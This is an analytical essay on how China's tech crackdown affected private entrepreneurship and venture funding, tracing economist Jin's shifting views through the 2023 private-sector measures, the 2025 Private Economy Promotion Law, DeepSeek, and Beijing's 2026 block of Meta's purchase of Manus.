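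Zero-COVID, the policy of suppressing every outbreak with lockdowns and travel limits, and the property slump then hit the whole economy. Jin told The Wire China in 2023 that the COVID rules had led many talented entrepreneurs to set up elsewhere, and in 2025 she listed the withdrawal of American venture funding among the economy's troubles. The slump made new companies less attractive investments because households were spending less. Both shocks should largely cancel out in Rong and colleagues' comparison because they were economy-wide. They won't cancel out completely, because the exposed industries include travel and ride-hailing, which suffer more than most when people stay at home.

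That study ends in January 2022, but much of the decline came afterwards. Venture capital investment in China fell by another 32 percent in 2024, to $33 billion, according to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*, which blames the crackdown, weak growth and American restrictions. By then the state was also a much larger investor. Jason Ma reports that state-run funds supplied about 80 percent of the capital, and that some demanded guaranteed returns or tried to recover money from failed start-ups. A founder in 2024 might have turned down such terms even if the crackdown had never happened. There is good evidence that the crackdown helped cause the relative loss in platform industries in 2021, but its share of the later decline is unknown.

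### "Technocratic errors"

In 2021 Jin had mentioned the risk of overkill only as a worry of "some outsiders". By May 2023 she had changed her assessment. She told The Wire China that the aims of the new rules were "not irrational", because the Chinese government, like Western governments, wanted to regulate big technology companies, curb monopolies and protect consumers' data. But she said officials had designed and carried out some of the policies badly, partly through "technocratic errors". The unintended result was "a big drop in confidence, and a lack of government credibility".

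A lecturer at Leiden University, writing in a forum on the crackdown (DigiChina, 2023), gives some support to Jin's account of the campaign's aims, as distinct from its execution. The lecturer argues that the campaign was a lasting "rectification" and that anyone paying attention could have foreseen it. Officials began drafting the data and privacy laws in 2018, and in 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an agenda that included many of the later measures. The collapse of peer-to-peer lending had cost investors 800 billion yuan and made regulators nervous. The lecturer adds that robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology were nearly or completely unaffected, and that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. This fits the growth that Rong and colleagues found outside the platform industries.

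The long preparation shows that the rules were not made on a whim, but not that a company could have predicted how officials would use them. The lecturer concedes that the intensity may have come as a surprise. In the same forum, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group reported that growth in new hiring at top platform companies was down 50 percent year on year in December 2021, while technology firms elsewhere were hiring eagerly. Investors also seem to have noticed how much freedom officials had. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) finds that share prices reacted more strongly to antitrust legislation in China than in Europe or America, and attributes this to a belief that the Chinese authority has more discretion.

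"Technocratic errors" seems too mild a description, since by Jin's own account of the "big bang", at least some of the shock was deliberate. Zhang's 2022 article offers a deeper explanation. It argues that while the leadership is promoting growth, regulators avoid challenging successful companies and report little bad news to their superiors. Problems build up until the leaders become alarmed. Every agency then rushes to show that it is acting, and the courts are too weak to restrain it. If Zhang is right, better technocrats would help only a little, because the same officials have good reason to be too lenient in one year and too harsh in the next. Jin called the episode a "learning process", but Zhang expects the swings to continue.

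### Do people still want to be entrepreneurs?

In August 2025 Jin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "not true at all" that Jack Ma's fall had discouraged people from starting companies. In her view, the incentives remain, young people still look up to Ma, and his fall merely showed entrepreneurs a different path. The South China Morning Post had earlier published the opposite opinion, that the clampdown had hurt entrepreneurship because people had little reason to build a large company if the government might punish them for it.

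Jin's denial is compatible with her 2023 concession, because graduates may admire Ma and want to start businesses but doubt that those businesses would be safe or fail to raise money for them. Rong and colleagues' finding that new founders steered away from platform-like businesses also fits Jin's talk of a different path. But Jin offered no survey or other figures about ambition, and the rise in registrations is weak support for her denial, since people also start small businesses when they can't find jobs.

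Jin's 2021 column is harder to reconcile with what she said later. In it, she dismissed the worry about innovation as "a convenient critique" and argued that smaller firms would gain from restraints on big ones. When The Wire China asked her in 2023 why ambitious entrepreneurs would stay in China, she talked about the huge domestic market and the obstacles abroad, and did not repeat the claim about smaller firms. She also said that China has to "tolerate some people getting very rich" to be as innovative as it hopes.

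## Chinese AI and the return to supporting private firms

In July 2023, two months after Jin called for a credible long-term commitment, the CPC Central Committee and State Council issued the *Opinions on Promoting the Development and Growth of the Private Economy*, better known as the 31 measures. The document put Beijing's friendlier policy toward private firms in writing, less than two weeks after regulators fined Ant.

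### The 31 measures

Several of the measures would have helped companies caught up in the crackdown. Officials are to keep regulation stable and predictable, stop enforcing the law selectively, and allow a reasonable transition period when policy changes. They should not use criminal or administrative powers to interfere in commercial disputes. They should also involve entrepreneurs in making and evaluating policy, which Jin had seen no sign of when she spoke to The Wire China that year. In August 2025 she was still warning about competitors who call the police, so by her account the measure on commercial disputes had not had much effect.

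In Measure 20, the government promises to support platform companies in creating jobs, encouraging consumption and competing abroad. It also calls for a "red and green light" system for private capital, with published examples of approved investments. These would show investors what the government favors, but the system also confirms that the government means to keep directing private money, and it may restrict investments in a few years that it approves now.

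Official figures support Jin's 2023 point that the government needs private firms. The gov.cn notice of the 2025 private-economy law puts their shares of output and employment close to the figures Jin gives. WilmerHale's *China Issues New Policy to Boost Private Economy* (2023) adds that their share of tax revenue rose from 48 percent in 2012 to 59.6 percent in 2021. But when the government returned to supporting private firms probably had more to do with the weak economy. Experts quoted in *Guideline issued to boost development of private sector* (2023) saw the measures as part of an effort to revive growth after COVID-19.

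### A meeting and a law

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and said that the Party's basic policies on the private sector "cannot and will not be changed", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) notes that it was the first such meeting since 2018. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because regulators stopped Ant's IPO only two years later. Xi also described the policies as long-established, which implies that the crackdown was consistent with them, so investors can infer little from his promise about the chance of another.

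The guest list is more informative. Yicai's list begins with the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural company New Hope, a chip company, a robot maker, and the phone and car company Xiaomi. All but New Hope make the kind of hardware Beijing wants. Jack Ma also attended, which suggests that the leadership had forgiven at least one platform founder.

The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect on 20 May 2025. Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, finds little new in the law, though it restates some useful protections. It bars the government from applying new rules to private firms retroactively, forbids unlawful fees and fines, and provides for punishing officials who treat private businesses unlawfully. An earlier draft would have required governments to report regularly to legislatures on what they had done for private firms, but the final version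 dropped this requirement. Companies can sue but seldom do, because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators.

One of Horsley's criticisms is that the law appears to require compensation when the government breaks a specific commitment to a company, but not when a general policy change destroys a business. The owners of the tutoring companies that Beijing forced to become non-profits in 2021 had no such commitment, so they would probably get nothing under the new law either. Foreign investors have a stronger claim, at least on paper, because China has promised them compensation for this kind of loss in more than 150 investment agreements.

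A similar promise to Chinese owners would come close to the credible commitment Jin asked for, because the government would have to compensate them for sudden reversals. But it would work only if courts were willing to order the state to pay. The current law may well restrain local officials who demand illegal fees, but it does very little to restrain the central government, which ran the crackdown.

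### Jin's reading in 2025

In 2023, Jin told The Wire China that it was time for the state to step back. At the World Bank in July 2025, she said that China was "arguably" at the point where the state could do so. She also said that the government's priorities had shifted back slightly towards the economy over the previous year.

Jin was gloomier on the Lex Fridman Podcast the following month. She said reform had slowed over the past 15 years, and she thought national security and politics were now probably the biggest barrier to growth. Officials used to advance by attempting bold reforms, she said, but now they try to be safe. She had told the World Bank audience that the anticorruption campaign was partly responsible. It had greatly reduced corruption but also weakened officials' incentives and made even a meal with a business owner dangerous for them. This is a problem for the mayor economy,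 which relies on officials who go out of their way to help companies.

Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?*, a forecast for 2026, describes a more serious problem in which local governments that are short of money have been pursuing companies in other parts of the country, a practice known as "long-arm fishing". In Jin's model, a company can restrain its own mayor by threatening to move away, but this threat doesn't work on an official from another province, who never had the company's jobs or taxes to lose.

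Asia Society's analysts expect a "managed hybrid" in which private firms do well in fields the Party favours, such as robotics, electric vehicles and AI, while entrepreneurs elsewhere remain cautious. They would be more impressed by court rulings in favour of private companies and by early-stage investment outside those fields. These are good tests because both are much harder to arrange than a televised meeting.

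### Party committees and golden shares

Many private companies have a Communist Party committee, and the 31 measures call for these committees to play a full part in fighting corruption inside firms. Jin told The Wire China in 2023 that, as far as she understood, they were mostly nominal, and a little costly but not a burden in practice. That may be true in an ordinary year, but a committee might act differently if the leadership turned against the company's industry, which is the situation that worries investors.

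In February 2026, Lizzi Lee and Jing Qian argued in Foreign Affairs that Beijing was replacing volatile crackdowns with steadier supervision. According to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026), golden shares (small state holdings with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto) and Party cells would keep companies in line with national goals. The argument has some merit. Guidelines from February 2026, for instance, specify which car data companies may send abroad, and Didi would have benefited from rules that clear before its New York listing. An official on the board can also object before the company acts, which is better than an investigation afterwards.

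But a golden share does not make a promise credible, because the state has so little money in the company that it has almost no financial reason to want it to succeed. Suppose a new crackdown takes $10 billion off a company's value. A state investor with 1 percent loses $100 million and keeps its veto. Hefei, which Jin says took a quarter of NIO, would have lost $2.5 billion, so it had a strong financial incentive to help the company succeed.

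### DeepSeek and "crisis innovation"

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, surprised the AI industry in January 2025 with a powerful model that anyone could download. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jin called it an example of "crisis innovation". She argued that China's chip industry had stalled for 20 years because Chinese companies could easily import the best chips and had no reason to spend tens of billions developing their own. When American export controls cut them off, companies and the government felt that their survival was at stake, and China caught up quickly. Jin thinks the controls may have backfired.

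In 2023 she had made the argument in more economic terms, saying that money once spent on imported chips would go to Chinese manufacturers, who could use it to improve. She accepted then that the controls might have hobbled the industry in the short run.

This is plausible for chipmakers, because the controls gave them customers who could no longer buy foreign chips. DeepSeek is an odd example, because it makes AI models and trained its best-known ones on American chips from Nvidia. A shortage may have pushed its engineers to use chips more efficiently, but Jin describes a different mechanism, and DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips. We can't tell whether the controls helped without knowing what Chinese AI companies would have built in their absence. Jin partly recognises this, since in the same answer she mentioned weak private investment and the withdrawal of American venture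 funding, and invited listeners to imagine what China might have done in a stronger economy.

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded DeepSeek. Liang therefore did not need venture funding from the outside investors whom the crackdown had made more cautious. He also started DeepSeek in 2023, when the crackdown was almost over, and in a field that regulators had not singled out. Because the company escaped nearly all of the damage that Rong and colleagues measured, its success is not evidence that the damage was small. It also provides no information about companies that were never founded.

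DeepSeek also came before the friendliest of the new policies. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* reports that Chinese shares in Hong Kong began a historic rally in January 2025, and that Xi's February meeting was meant to build on good news from private business. Asia Society's analysts think DeepSeek's breakthrough reminded Beijing that it could not replace private entrepreneurs. On this account, a private AI company's success helped bring about the warmer policy of 2025 rather than resulting from it.

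### Did the crackdown push money into AI?

Jin does not appear to have made the bolder defence of the crackdown, that it moved money and talent out of shopping and delivery apps and into chips and AI, or to have tied the crackdown to AI investment at all. She came closest in May 2023, when she told Project Syndicate that huge amounts of capital were flowing into technologies like semiconductors while fintech and platforms might never recover. But she attributed the flow into semiconductors to a surge in domestic demand.

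Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Rong and colleagues found that investment grew outside the platform industries, which fits Zhang's view that the campaign drove capital towards "hard tech". But their finding covers a very broad group of industries, and investment in them could have grown anyway. In the same years, American export controls were making Chinese chips more valuable, and government funds were looking for technology companies to back. It would be very hard to separate the effect of the crackdown from the effects of these other changes.

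Jin offers only an anecdote about where talent went, and it counts against the idea that workers moved into fields such as chip design. She told the World Bank that many tutors who lost their jobs in 2021 became even more successful by selling products in online videos. The story shows resilience, but these tutors moved from one consumer business to another.

The argument also does not account for how much Chinese AI depends on the companies that regulators punished or restrained. *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* (Hsu, 2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai as companies that officials reportedly met with to discuss limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Alibaba's fine and ByteDance's retreat from investing in other companies suggest that, if the campaign freed some money for AI, it also held back two of the companies best able to spend it on AI.

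A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes an approach much like Jin's "innovate first, regulate later" and acknowledges that its sudden policy swings can frighten investors, as they did in the crackdown. A successful AI start-up might reasonably wonder when the government will start to regulate it more strictly.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Butterfly Effect laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025. Meta announced in December that it was buying the business, and Chinese officials began looking into the sale in January.

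On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement gave no reasons, according to Chan, Leung and Chan's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then the Manus website described the company as part of Meta. In August Manus said that it would become independent again, and China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a major international technology deal.

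Beijing has a reasonable case. Many governments review foreign purchases of important technology, and an analyst quoted by Chan and colleagues compared the ban to America's export controls and investment curbs. The legal basis also looks firmer than it was for Didi. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) traces the decision to foreign investment rules in force since 2021, and thinks it was probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in Chinese AI. Asia Times reported that, according to state media, Beijing still supported companies expanding abroad but objected to "Singapore washing", that is, companies changing their address to escape Chinese control.

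However, neither Manus nor Meta could easily have worked this out beforehand. The order did not name any law that had been broken, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* warns that the commission's powers are broad enough to reach investments in any industry. Later rules made the policy clearer for future founders, but they came too late for Manus. According to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*, these rules cover technology and key employees even when the company for sale is not formally Chinese.

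The commission stopped one sale and Manus is still in business, so the case is not evidence of a second tech crackdown. It does show that national security limits official support for private firms, and that Beijing decides where the limit is, if necessary after a deal has closed. Private-sector confidence probably suffered most among venture capitalists, who saw a three-year-old start-up sell for $2 billion and then saw the government cancel the sale. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chilling effect across the industry.

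The Next Web also reports that Beijing has restricted travel by leading AI researchers and told start-ups including Moonshot and StepFun to reject American capital. Jin had counted the loss of American venture funding among China's difficulties in 2025, but by 2026 the Chinese government was telling some start-ups to refuse such funding.

### The Five-Year Plan and Jin's April 2026 commentary

Jin's commentary on the 2026–30 plan appeared in the same month as the Manus ban but mentions neither Manus nor the tech crackdown. It also leaves out credible commitment, which in May 2023 she treated as the main condition for recovery. Jin now argues that only consumption is strong enough to sustain China's growth. Technology can't sustain it alone, because high-end manufacturing made up only about 6 percent of GDP in 2025. The plan therefore aims to make households feel secure enough to spend, partly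 through better pensions, cheaper childcare and more free education.

In 2023, Jin mainly blamed lost confidence. She now says under-consumption has long been embedded in the system, which brings her closer to Michael Pettis, who thinks China's growth model was failing before the crackdown. If she is right, a better private-economy law would not have done much for investment, since companies have little reason to expand when customers aren't buying. But both explanations can be true. Jin says spending on services lags furthest behind, and platform companies, which regulators hit hardest, are well placed to sell them.

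The commentary addresses one of the weaknesses the crackdown exposed. China's stock market is worth about 100 trillion yuan, or 77 percent of GDP, compared with 100 to 120 percent in mature markets. Jin wants a better IPO system, stronger corporate governance, and more "patient capital" from pension funds and insurers. She also wants foreign investors to take part, but with China depending on them less.

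Patient capital could help companies whose research takes many years to pay off, but it would not necessarily make them more independent. According to the China Leadership Monitor, Beijing is rebuilding the financial system to accept more technological risk without giving investors more autonomy from the Party. Better access to the stock market would be a clearer gain for founders, particularly now that selling an AI company to an American buyer has become difficult.
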